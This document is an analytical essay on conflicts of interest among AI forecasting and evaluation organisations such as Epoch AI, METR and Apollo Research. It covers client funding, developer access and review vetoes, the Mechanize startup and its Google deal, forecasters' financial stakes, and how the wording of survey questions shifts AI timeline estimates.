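| Research groups | METR | Software engineering benchmark (2025) |
| | AI Index | Joint report on the cost of AI development (2024/25) |

Developers mostly want tests. An outside score is worth more to a developer than its own, which customers have reason to doubt. But a client can also discuss the test's settings with the tester. Epoch lists the 2026 test of Google's AI co-mathematician as work for Google DeepMind, and Google's system ran without the limits on text that Epoch usually sets. Google's paper disclosed this, but readers who saw only the record score could have assumed that all the systems were tested under the same conditions.

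Epoch has worked for four competing developers, so it has less reason to favour one of them than if it had a single large client. A developer that has never hired Epoch might still wonder whether its models get the same attention as those of Epoch's clients.

Clients outside the big AI companies can also prefer certain results. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has many electricity companies as members, and a utility that wants permission to build a power plant would find a forecast of high demand useful. Blitzy sells AI software for programming, so a good result in a software engineering evaluation could help its sales.

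METR is on the list, which shows that these groups also work for one another. METR refuses developers' money but works with a group that takes it.

Much less is public about what clients pay Good Judgment for its forecasts, or Metaculus for tournaments and its Pro Forecasters' time. Clients usually want forecasts to be right, and Good Judgment's reputation for accuracy is its main selling point. This incentive to be accurate works well for questions that resolve within months, but a client that buys a forecast about 2045 will pay long before anyone knows whether the forecast was good.

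### How Epoch chooses clients and sets its prices

Before taking on a client, Epoch asks whether the client makes important decisions about AI, whether the project will improve Epoch's understanding of AI, and whether Epoch can publish the results. It also asks whether it will have full editorial independence over publishable outputs, whether it can learn from the client, and whether it is getting a good price.

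Most of these are preferences, so a project can do badly on one and still go ahead. For example, Epoch says it prioritizes public work but sometimes keeps results private, as when it advises governments on sensitive topics. It calls these cases exceptions and tries to find a compromise with the client.

Epoch's promise of editorial independence covers only "publishable outputs". It protects readers from a published report that the client has rewritten. But if a contract keeps a commissioned study private, Epoch could write exactly what it believes and keep its promise without the public seeing any of the study.

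Epoch now also commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and any data-access agreement with industry. Under that commitment, it could not sign another contract like the one for FrontierMath, under which OpenAI decided when Epoch could name OpenAI.

Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't accidentally subsidize its clients. If it charged Google less than a project cost, for example, Epoch's donors would in effect be giving money to Google. Epoch reinvests any profit, mainly in its public research.

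A hedge fund can easily pay a consultant's rates, but a newspaper or a small charity usually can't, so paid work will tend to answer the questions of organizations with large budgets. Epoch's donors can correct for this by funding research that no client would buy, and profit from client work helps fund it too. But if Epoch came to rely on that profit, losing a few clients could force it to cut its public work.

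### What private work for investors means for public forecasts

An investor is in some ways a better client than an AI developer, which may want a flattering score. A hedge fund loses money if it trades on a wrong forecast, so it has a strong reason to want honest work and to complain about mistakes.

Investors profit from knowing things that other people don't. Suppose a forecasting group has published an estimate that the supply of AI chips will grow by 40% next year. A hedge fund pays the group to look more closely, and the new estimate is 70%. The fund wants to buy shares in chipmakers before anyone else finds out, so the contract keeps the work private for six months. Until then, the group's website still shows 40%, even though its staff no longer believe that estimate.

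The group could remove the old figure, but that might tip off other investors and break the contract. A better contract would keep the client's report private and let the group update its public estimates using public data. The fund would get less for its money and might look for a group that made fewer demands.

Secrecy can also distort the public record even when every study is honest. Suppose ten clients each commission an estimate of chip growth, and six estimates come out at 40% and four at 70%. The average is 52%. If the clients allow publication of only the six unsurprising estimates, the public average is 40%. If the surprising estimates were low instead, the public average would be too high.

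Nothing public suggests that Epoch's work for investors has had this effect. Epoch lists the subject of Sequoia's project as reinforcement learning, a way of training AI models by trial and error. For Bridgewater, it lists only consultations. In these, Epoch may have mostly been explaining work it had already published, in which case there would be little to hide. The clients' questions may also have led Epoch to study something useful that it later published.

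Forecasting groups would help readers by stating whether their public estimates reflect everything they know. A group could do this without naming a client or revealing a result, just by promising never to leave up an estimate that its private work has shown to be wrong.

### Three policies on developers' money

METR, Epoch and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, all work with AI developers but have different rules about payment.

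METR doesn't accept compensation for any of its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR says that independence and trustworthiness are priorities, and that independent funding has been crucial for pursuing the research it considers most promising. A donor-funded group can drop a line of research that no longer seems useful, even if a developer would have paid to continue it.

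When METR reviews a developer's safety claims for free, donors pay for a service that benefits one of the richest companies in the world. Epoch's pricing is meant to avoid this. METR's ban on payment also does not cover free access to models, which is valuable.

Apollo takes the opposite approach and generally asks developers to pay the market price. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluation should develop into an industry like larger, established ones, in which evaluators get fair pay for their work. It sets several limits:

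- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It accepts no other grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from the evaluation of that developer.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

Without the limit on other grants, a developer could pay an ordinary fee for the evaluation and send a generous grant a month later.

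But Apollo's rules can't remove the incentive to get hired again. Suppose an evaluator earns a fixed $200,000 for a report, and a harsh report would reduce its chance of getting the same contract next year from 90% to 60%. The harsh report would lose it an expected $60,000, or 30% of its fee. So even though the contract fixes the fee, the evaluator's expected future income depends on its findings. The recusal rule doesn't help either, because losing a client affects the jobs of all staff, including those who own no shares.

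Apollo's publication policy makes this harder to check. Because some of its findings could be dangerous if misused, Apollo assigns each new project its highest level of secrecy and requires a reason to lower it. The rule is defensible for research on dangerous AI, but when a result never appears, outsiders can't tell whether Apollo withheld it for safety or to please a client.

Epoch accepts commissions from developers and relies on disclosure and editorial independence to manage conflicts of interest. It reasons that clients who make important decisions about AI give useful feedback and that their fees help pay for public research. It has the same problem with repeat business as Apollo, and the problem is worse in one respect because Epoch also publishes comparisons of its clients' products. Epoch may leave engagements worth less than $30,000 out of its disclosures. One engagement of that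 size is unlikely to corrupt anyone, but four or five for the same client could add up. Readers also can't tell whether a listed client paid $35,000 or $3 million.

If money were the only concern, METR's policy would be the safest of the three. It would also be the hardest to copy, since few groups can raise enough from donors to do without clients. A group that must take developers' money would do better to combine Apollo's limits on what a developer can offer with Epoch's public list of clients than to adopt either alone.

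### Dependence without payment

METR's research and engineering, as well as its evaluations, use large amounts of free tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. In its 2025 fundraising post, METR described this free access as one of its conflicting incentives and said that several companies provided it continuously, even when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them.

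METR could probably use some of the $71 million that donors promised it in 2026 to replace the tokens, since anyone can buy tokens for a released model. But it couldn't buy access to a developer's unreleased models, internal data or staff for interviews if the developer stopped providing it.

Twelve of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists came from partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR sometimes tests American models without the developers' help too, but it does so after release, when the public is already using them.

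The terms of access used to be much worse. In early 2023 METR, then part of another organization, tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. METR later said it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and asked people not to call the work an audit.

METR criticized Anthropic in detail in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on terms described in an appendix. Under their non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic read the review before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR could have told readers about any redactions, but Anthropic made none. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the whole review because the process was still a pilot. In future, METR wants companies to be able to redact reviews but not veto them.

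Anthropic would have had trouble using its veto quietly, because it had agreed that METR could say publicly, at any point in the process, that a review was under way. If METR had said so and the review had never appeared, people would have asked why. This safeguard is useful, and it is easy for a company to accept because it doesn't require revealing anything about its models.

A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it. METR's staff knew that two months of work might be wasted if Anthropic objected strongly enough, and they could have softened some sentences without noticing. METR rejected the main evidence behind Anthropic's argument, so the published review doesn't look soft, but it also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. A review that called a new model dangerous just before its launch would harm Anthropic far more, and would be a much better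 test of whether the company would allow publication.

Anthropic also controlled much of the evidence. Its argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, five of whom had initially given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant. METR worried that such conversations could push people towards reassuring answers, and it received only summaries of them. It had no particular reason to suspect strong pressure but couldn't rule it out.

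METR reduced this dependence by using evidence that Anthropic didn't control. It had its own test results, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research. METR wrote that without that evidence it would probably have demanded much more information and rated some of the problems as critical. A reviewer of an unreleased model would have no record of public use to consult.

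METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. Anthropic planned changes to its report in response, and METR then wrote an updated review that dropped two criticisms, including one about the miscounted survey answer. METR published both versions and recommended the original. The updated version still describes the survey complaint in an appendix, but its summary lists no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

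This kind of exchange has become routine. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and none of any other developer's. Anthropic deserves some credit for repeatedly letting outsiders criticize it in public. But METR now has more to lose if Anthropic withdraws. The arrangement can also mislead people who compare companies, because only developers that invite reviews can receive bad ones.

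Under METR's confidentiality policy, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, including which developer METR is working with, and they use codenames to discuss them. This makes leaks less likely. It may also protect METR's other research from bias, since a colleague who doesn't know about a partnership can't favor the partner because of it. But outsiders can't tell whether METR is negotiating access with a company while publishing research about it.

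### Pooled funding and independence rules

Having a third party choose the evaluator could weaken the tie between evaluator and client. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million, based on annual spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Assessors would have to rotate away from a company after a set period.

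Koivula and Tlaie compare the present situation to Arthur Andersen's. The accounting firm audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. A pooled fund would deal fairly well with this problem, because OpenAI could not punish Apollo for a harsh report by hiring somebody else the next year.

The fund would do much less for METR, which already takes no money from developers. METR's difficulty is access, and a company could pay its full share into the fund while giving assessors little to examine. Koivula and Tlaie recognize that assessors need sufficient access and suggest providing it through secure computing environments and encrypted analysis. These methods would make it safer for companies to cooperate but wouldn't require them to.

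The fund would also need protection from the companies that finance it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked the fund's choice of assessors could threaten to leave. Even a well-run fund would have great power over a small field, as Coefficient Giving does now, because an assessor it rejected might find no other funder. The fund's income would rise and fall with spending on AI, so the assessors would share an interest in the boom continuing.

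Forecasting groups would probably get only part of the benefit. The fund would pay for safety assessments, which could include some of METR's work, but a forecast of chip production or a survey of AI researchers wouldn't qualify.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on rules for auditors and developers. Its co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo and Epoch, who don't necessarily endorse every claim. The paper calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and auditors. It also calls for standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

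Of these, standard terms would be the most useful to a group in METR's position. If METR alone refused to accept a veto, a developer could choose another evaluator that allowed one, but if every evaluator refused, the developer would have to give up the veto or do without an outside review. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff have already contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A standard like this only works if developers can't easily find a qualified evaluator who ignores it.

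Brundage and colleagues also want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. METR's exchange with Anthropic shows that the two can be hard to separate. Fixing the miscounted answer was plainly a correction, but arguing over whether a survey question was biased could be either. METR published the review from before Anthropic's changes, which lets readers judge for themselves.

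Cooling-off periods have a bigger drawback, because many of the people METR would like to hire work at the developers. If they had to wait a year to evaluate a former employer, their knowledge would be out of date when they started. A shorter ban, limited to the former employer's models, would still give some protection while losing less expertise.

Governments can deal with access more directly by making audits compulsory. Under an Illinois law signed in July 2026, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These developers will no longer be able to avoid review by refusing to cooperate, but they will still choose their auditors and may not rehire one that embarrasses them. Combining the law with a pooled fund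 would address this, because developers would have to admit auditors they hadn't chosen.

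## Do forecasters stand to gain from the futures they forecast?

Some AI forecasters own companies or shares that could gain value if their predictions come true. In April 2025, three researchers from Epoch AI announced Mechanize, a company that helps AI developers automate office work. Epoch also invests in AI stocks. Leopold Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund after writing a famous forecast, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project earned shares in OpenAI when he worked there. Such stakes may show that forecasters believe their predictions, or may reward them for exaggerating.

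### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) promised simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would "enable the full automation of the economy". They described the potential market as all the wages people earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

Mechanize's investors were Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, and Marcus Abramovitch. Friedman had also paid for the FrontierMath pilot, and Abramovitch later argued that donors should stop funding forecasting. Some press reports also named Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, but he isn't on the list Mechanize published with its announcement.

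Many people who followed Epoch were angry. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor, and that another critic saw the news as nearly confirming that Epoch's research had contributed to the development of more powerful AI. Epoch didn't immediately comment to Dyos. TechCrunch reported that one Epoch director had joked on X about getting a "comms crisis" for his birthday.

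Epoch AI has since said more generally that it is neutral on whether AI progress is good, and that its staff disagree on the question. It accepts that some of its projects may speed up AI development, but says it chooses them to improve public understanding.

Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments to the leading AI developers. Each environment gives an AI model a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, along with a working codebase and a program that grades the result. The developer uses the grade as a reward signal to train the model. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, the company wants to combine these environments with recordings of people at work. It hopes to produce agents that can plan, delegate and correct their own mistakes, and eventually do a software developer's whole job.

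In May 2026 Mechanize also released a benchmark, GBA Eval, which gives an AI agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance handheld console from scratch. The company said existing public tests sometimes overestimate or underestimate what models can do, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). The complaint is reasonable, but a company that sells training for long tasks benefits from a test on which models without that training do badly.

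In April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. The new investors included Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. The valuation is based on the sale of less than 2% of the company.

In August, Google was in talks to pay far more, over $1.5 billion, to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). The licence would be non-exclusive, so Mechanize could still sell to Google's competitors. Google wanted help with coding, where its agents had a weaker reputation than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

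By September Google had completed a deal with Mechanize, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu and more than a dozen engineers had joined Google DeepMind, and Mechanize had a new chief executive. The final price is unclear. If it was close to $1.5 billion, Google paid about 30 times the total of the gifts with stated amounts on Epoch's donor list. Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, now works for a company that is Epoch's client and whose models Epoch tests.

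### Did charitable donations pay for a startup?

Critics have made three complaints about Mechanize: that charitable money paid to train a commercial team, that Epoch's research served the later business, and that the founders' forecasts were slanted. The first is partly true. Open Philanthropy, which provided most of Epoch's donations, didn't invest in Mechanize, but its grants helped pay the founders' salaries while they built their expertise and reputations.

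Research charities often train people who later take better-paid jobs, and few donors would want to stop them from leaving. It would be more serious if the founders had built the company while donors were paying for their time. Barnett had already left Epoch when the three announced Mechanize, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so", as Erdil wrote on X. The company already had investors by then, so the founders must have arranged at least some of the funding while Besiroglu and Erdil still worked at Epoch.

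This doesn't show that they used Epoch's working hours or its unpublished data. One commenter in an online discussion thought Mechanize had bought intellectual property from Epoch. If it did, some of the early work probably took place at the charity, but the charity received something in return. Epoch's list of clients and collaborations doesn't include Mechanize.

Universities face the same problem when professors start companies. The university commonly owns inventions made with its resources and licenses them to the new company for fees or shares. A donor could ask a forecasting group to adopt a similar rule, and to require staff to tell their managers as soon as they start raising money for a business. The ownership rule would be hard to apply to skills and ideas, which were probably most of what the Mechanize founders took with them.

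The overlap was also a conflict of interest. Besiroglu was Epoch's associate director, and Mechanize planned to sell to the companies whose models Epoch evaluated, so a harsh evaluation could have annoyed a future customer. Epoch still published its low score for OpenAI's o3 in the month Mechanize launched. That is evidence against Epoch protecting its staff's future customers, although readers can't know whether it protected them in other decisions.

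### Did Epoch's research help the business?

Benchmarks and training environments both need realistic tasks and a reliable way to grade the answers. Someone who can write hard, automatically graded problems can therefore use that skill to measure AI or to improve it.

Epoch also researched the economics of automation. In March 2025, a month before the launch, Epoch published Erdil and Barnett's essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Barnett and colleagues made the same claim in their announcement, betting that most of AI's value would come from ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center", a reference to Anthropic's vision of AI as a large team of brilliant scientists. This overlap is the strongest evidence that their research at Epoch and their business plan were connected.

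But the essay was public, so anyone could have used it to start a competing company. The donors had also paid for this kind of published analysis. The founders' private advantage came from their experience, their contacts at AI developers, and whatever they had learned that Epoch hadn't published.

Much of this risk exists even if nobody leaves. Epoch AI's benchmarks help developers find weaknesses in their models. It also lists its work on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data and computing power, among the research that may advance the technology. A donor who wants to slow AI down could object to that work regardless of who started Mechanize, while one who mainly wants the public to understand AI might think it was worth the risk.

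### Did the founders slant their forecasts?

If the founders had exaggerated to attract investors, their forecasts should have become more dramatic around the time of the launch. Some of their published opinions can be compared:

| Subject | Earlier view | View around or after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will be able to do nearly all remote work (Erdil) | In about 40 years, so around 2063 (November 2023) | Around 2045 (April 2025) |
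| Growth about ten times faster if AI can replace human labour (Erdil and Besiroglu) | Plausible, but high confidence is unwarranted (September 2023) | "Explosive" growth is "likely" (April 2025) |

Erdil gave his 40-year estimate in an online discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time and expected the same thing in about four years. Erdil gave his newer estimate on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who was one of Mechanize's investors. The questions were worded slightly differently, but his predicted date moved roughly 18 years earlier in a year and a half.

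That is a big change, but people with no stake in Mechanize were making similar changes to their forecasts. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI models also improved a lot between Erdil's two estimates, especially at coding and mathematics. His new date was still later than those of many people in the industry.

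Mechanize's founders stayed fairly cautious after the launch. According to *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, an anonymous summary of an interview in the New York Times, they thought automating all labour could take 10 to 30 years. If they had only wanted to excite investors, they could have promised it in five.

A long timeline can also be good for Mechanize's business. If AI models were about to learn office work by themselves, nobody would need to buy simulated offices. Barnett and colleagues wrote that models were unreliable, struggled to act independently and couldn't carry out long plans. Mechanize benefits if developers believe three claims its founders have argued for: that current models have serious weaknesses, that the right training can fix them, and that fixing them would be worth trillions of dollars.

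Their views on growth are harder to explain by general progress in AI. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and concluded that high confidence in it wasn't justified, but in the Mechanize announcement the founders call it likely. Both statements are about what would happen after AI had replaced human workers, so faster progress towards that point isn't a reason to become more confident. The founders may have found better arguments, or they may have written a shorter, more enthusiastic text because they were launching a company.

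Barnett's record suggests that he would change his mind even when it cost him money. In 2022 he and Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected powerful AI soon, using milestones such as scores on standard tests. In March 2023 Barnett decided he would probably lose and conceded early. He had therefore come to expect faster progress two years before Mechanize. He also argued publicly against a long pause in AI development in 2023, so his support for rapid development predated Mechanize too.

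The record doesn't support the claim that Mechanize's founders gave early dates to promote the company. It is more plausible that the business affected their judgment about where AI's value would come from, since they published their argument about that just before launching a company based on it. But the belief could equally have come first and given them the idea for the company. To tell which came first, an outsider would need to know when they started planning Mechanize and what their drafts said before then.

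### The founders' defence

The founders argue that automation would give people much higher living standards, along with goods and services that nobody can imagine yet. On this view, delay is harmful because people who die or stay poor in the meantime miss the benefits. In a later essay, they also argue that technology largely follows its own course, so someone will automate work whether or not the founders take part.

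These two arguments are hard to combine. If automation would arrive at about the same time without Mechanize, the company does little harm but also brings little benefit. If it makes automation arrive much sooner, its founders can claim credit for the benefits but also share responsibility for the harm.

Besiroglu also told TechCrunch that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in roles that AI can't perform. He added that people have income from rents, dividends and government welfare, so they could be better off even if wages fell. The argument about wages works for partial automation, but the full automation that Mechanize wants would leave no such roles, and people without property or shares would depend on welfare.

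Some people who disagreed with Mechanize's founders still thought the accusations of betrayal were unfair. The founders had argued for their views on public forums for years and had presented Mechanize as a business with a large market, without claiming it would make AI safer. This answers the charge that they deceived people about their goals, but it doesn't help donors who had assumed Epoch's staff shared their worries about rapid progress.

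### Epoch AI's investments

Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It says any gains would give it more money in scenarios where its work matters most. An earlier version of its funding page disclosed the investments under the heading "Conflict of Interest". The current version discloses them in answer to the question "Do you invest in AI?" and adds that the stocks are part of a diversified portfolio.

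The reasoning is a form of hedging, in which the group accepts having less money if AI stalls in order to have more if AI takes off. Suppose a forecasting group has $10 million in reserves and puts $2 million of that into AI stocks. If AI takes off and the stocks triple, the group will have $14 million when governments and the public most need its research. If AI stalls and the stocks lose half their value, it will have $9 million, but also less to study.

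The direct incentive to exaggerate is probably small. If one of Epoch's reports raised the price of the stocks it holds by 1%, which would be a remarkable effect for a small nonprofit, Epoch would gain $20,000. That is less than a thousandth of the grant it received from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. An employee who wanted to protect Epoch's finances would have much more reason to worry about Coefficient Giving's opinion than about stock prices.

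Epoch doesn't say on its funding page how large its holdings are or which companies they include. Readers would want to know if it owned shares in a chipmaker whose sales it estimates, because one report could move that stock much more than it could move a broad fund. Epoch could mostly solve this by buying index funds and letting an outside manager choose when to trade. It would keep nearly all of the hedge and couldn't trade on its own research before publishing it.

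The hedge may also be less useful than it looks, because several of Epoch's donors hold investments in AI or technology and can probably give more during an AI boom anyway. In a crash, Epoch's donations and reserves could shrink at the same time.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner worked on safety research at OpenAI until it fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that human-level AI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and that companies would spend enormous sums on chips, data centers and electricity. He also started an investment firm based on the same outlook. Its early backers included Friedman, Gross and Patrick Collison, who all later invested in Mechanize.

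The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. Carl Shulman, who was the fund's director of research, has donated to Epoch AI, as has Aschenbrenner, whose gift paid for a pilot of a new benchmark. Good public data on AI is obviously useful to Aschenbrenner, but it is also useful to his competitors.

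Aschenbrenner's fund is evidence that he believes at least part of his forecast. If spending on AI collapsed, he would lose money and his reputation as an investor. But a fund manager also earns fees on other people's money. At a common rate of 2%, annual fees on $1.5 billion would be $30 million, even if the investments made nothing. A widely read essay helps attract clients, so he could profit from it well before 2027.

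His fund's good results in 2025 support his prediction of an investment boom much more than his date for human-level AI. A fund that owns chipmakers and power companies can do well because AI developers are spending heavily, even if their models never reach human level.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's OpenAI shares

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though The New York Times reported that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

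After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares, so Kokotajlo could keep his without signing. But he hadn't known this when he refused. He was willing to lose a fortune to speak freely, which is much better evidence of sincerity than a stake that would gain value if the forecast came true.

If Kokotajlo still owns the shares, he benefits when investors expect AI to advance quickly, as they might after reading *AI 2027*. But in one of the scenario's endings AI kills nearly everyone, and Kokotajlo wants governments to slow the race between AI companies. Strict regulation could easily cost him more than investors' excitement would earn him.

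He also expected rapid progress before he had any shares. In 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI, he wrote a detailed scenario of AI progress up to 2026. The shares can't have caused that belief, although they could make it harder for him to give up. Selling them would remove this doubt, and readers could check a sale more easily than his motives.

### When does a stake show sincerity?

People often trust forecasters more when they put money behind their predictions. Whether they should depends on when the money is paid out. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI can do most programmers' jobs by 2030. Someone who believes the chance is 30% but pays 60 cents for the contract to look confident can expect to lose 30 cents by exaggerating, as long as she has to hold the contract until 2030.

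Shares work differently because the owner can sell them before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose the same person owns $1 million of stock in an AI company. She believes the chance is 30% but publishes a forecast of 60%, which raises the share price by 2%. She can sell the next day and gain about $20,000, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

Mechanize's founders could become rich without ever finding out whether their forecast of full automation was right. Their position was closer to owning shares, which can be sold before the forecast is settled, than to holding a contract that pays only if the forecast comes true. Google was discussing a $1.5 billion deal 16 months after the company's launch, while the forecast may take decades to settle. Google presumably wanted skilled engineers and useful software, not the forecast.

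Several kinds of evidence help separate belief from salesmanship:

- **Dates.** A forecast published years before the stake, like Kokotajlo's, can't be a result of it.
- **Comparison with other forecasters.** If someone's estimate changes much more than those of similar people without a stake, the stake becomes a more likely cause.
- **Unprofitable conclusions.** A forecaster who publishes findings that hurt her own investments is more believable.
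- **Trades.** Someone who predicts a boom but quietly sells her shares probably doesn't believe the prediction.

Large American investment managers have to report many of their holdings every quarter, so outsiders can partly check Aschenbrenner's trades against his statements. Most staff at forecasting nonprofits don't have to report theirs.

### Rules on staff trading and betting

Employees at these organizations sometimes learn things that could move markets. A tester may know a new model's score days before its developer announces it, and a data analyst may notice a change in chip production before investors do. They could use this knowledge to buy shares or bet on a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events.

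A prediction market might sell contracts for 25 cents that pay $1 if any model scores above 80% on a certain benchmark this month. An employee of the organization that runs the benchmark could quadruple her money if she bought contracts after seeing a model score 84%. Worse, an employee who had already placed her bet would have a reason to mark a doubtful answer correct. This would make the benchmark less reliable even if the organization itself had no stake in the result.

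Apollo Research's recusal rule for staff with a financial interest in a developer covers shares but might not cover a bet on a benchmark score. Epoch AI discloses its own investments on its funding page but gives no rule there for what its staff may own or bet on. It may have an internal rule, but readers can't take into account a rule they don't know about.

A rule that barred staff from betting on questions their own organization's results will settle, and from trading on unpublished data, would prevent most of the harm. Staff could still bet publicly on AI progress in general. A ban on every bet about AI would go too far, because public bets with clear terms show what forecasters really believe and make them pay for mistakes, as Barnett's did.

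## Can a sponsor shape a forecast by choosing the questions?

A sponsor can change what a forecast appears to show by choosing the questions, without influencing the answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, and a sponsor that paid for only one of the questions would have gotten only one of them.

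There is no public evidence that a sponsor has improperly influenced the questions in an AI forecast. But sponsors do choose topics, and in its public notices about the exercises it paid for, Open Philanthropy doesn't say who approved the wording of the questions.

### Choosing the topic

Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, with 111 questions on four subjects: scores on AI benchmarks, computing power, the number of new research papers, and economic indicators such as the value of technology companies. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared the forecasts with the outcomes of the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasters had no bias towards expecting fast or slow progress, but they expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much on computing power and research papers.

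If Open Philanthropy had paid only for questions about benchmarks, readers would have concluded that forecasters were too cautious about AI. Questions about computing power alone would have given the opposite impression. Prieto also doubted that the questions about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers were relevant to AI, because these machines mostly run scientific simulations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also gave different impressions depending on the question in spring 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2050. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work. A sponsor would have gotten a forecast about the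 next four years or about the middle of the century, depending on whether it was interested in software or the whole economy.

### Asking about tasks or occupations

AI Impacts asked some randomly chosen respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. It told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The tasks question got 1,714 answers and the occupations question got 774.

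In every round of its survey, AI Impacts has found a gap of more than 50 years between the dates forecast for automating all tasks and all occupations. The dates should be close, because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. In 2016 researchers put the automation of all occupations 122 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The gap had narrowed to 56 years in that round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

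| Survey round | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the two questions differed in more than one word. AI Impacts told only respondents to the tasks question to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the occupations question first had to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that occupation may have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

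Some respondents may also have misread the question, since even specialists writing a review of the field did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although AI Impacts had told respondents to ignore adoption.

The answer format also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years in which the chance of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gave the other half three dates and asked for the chance of the event by each. For the tasks question in 2023, an even chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. AI Impacts gave the two formats equal weight, but a survey that used only one would have produced a date of about 2040 with the first or 2057 with the second.

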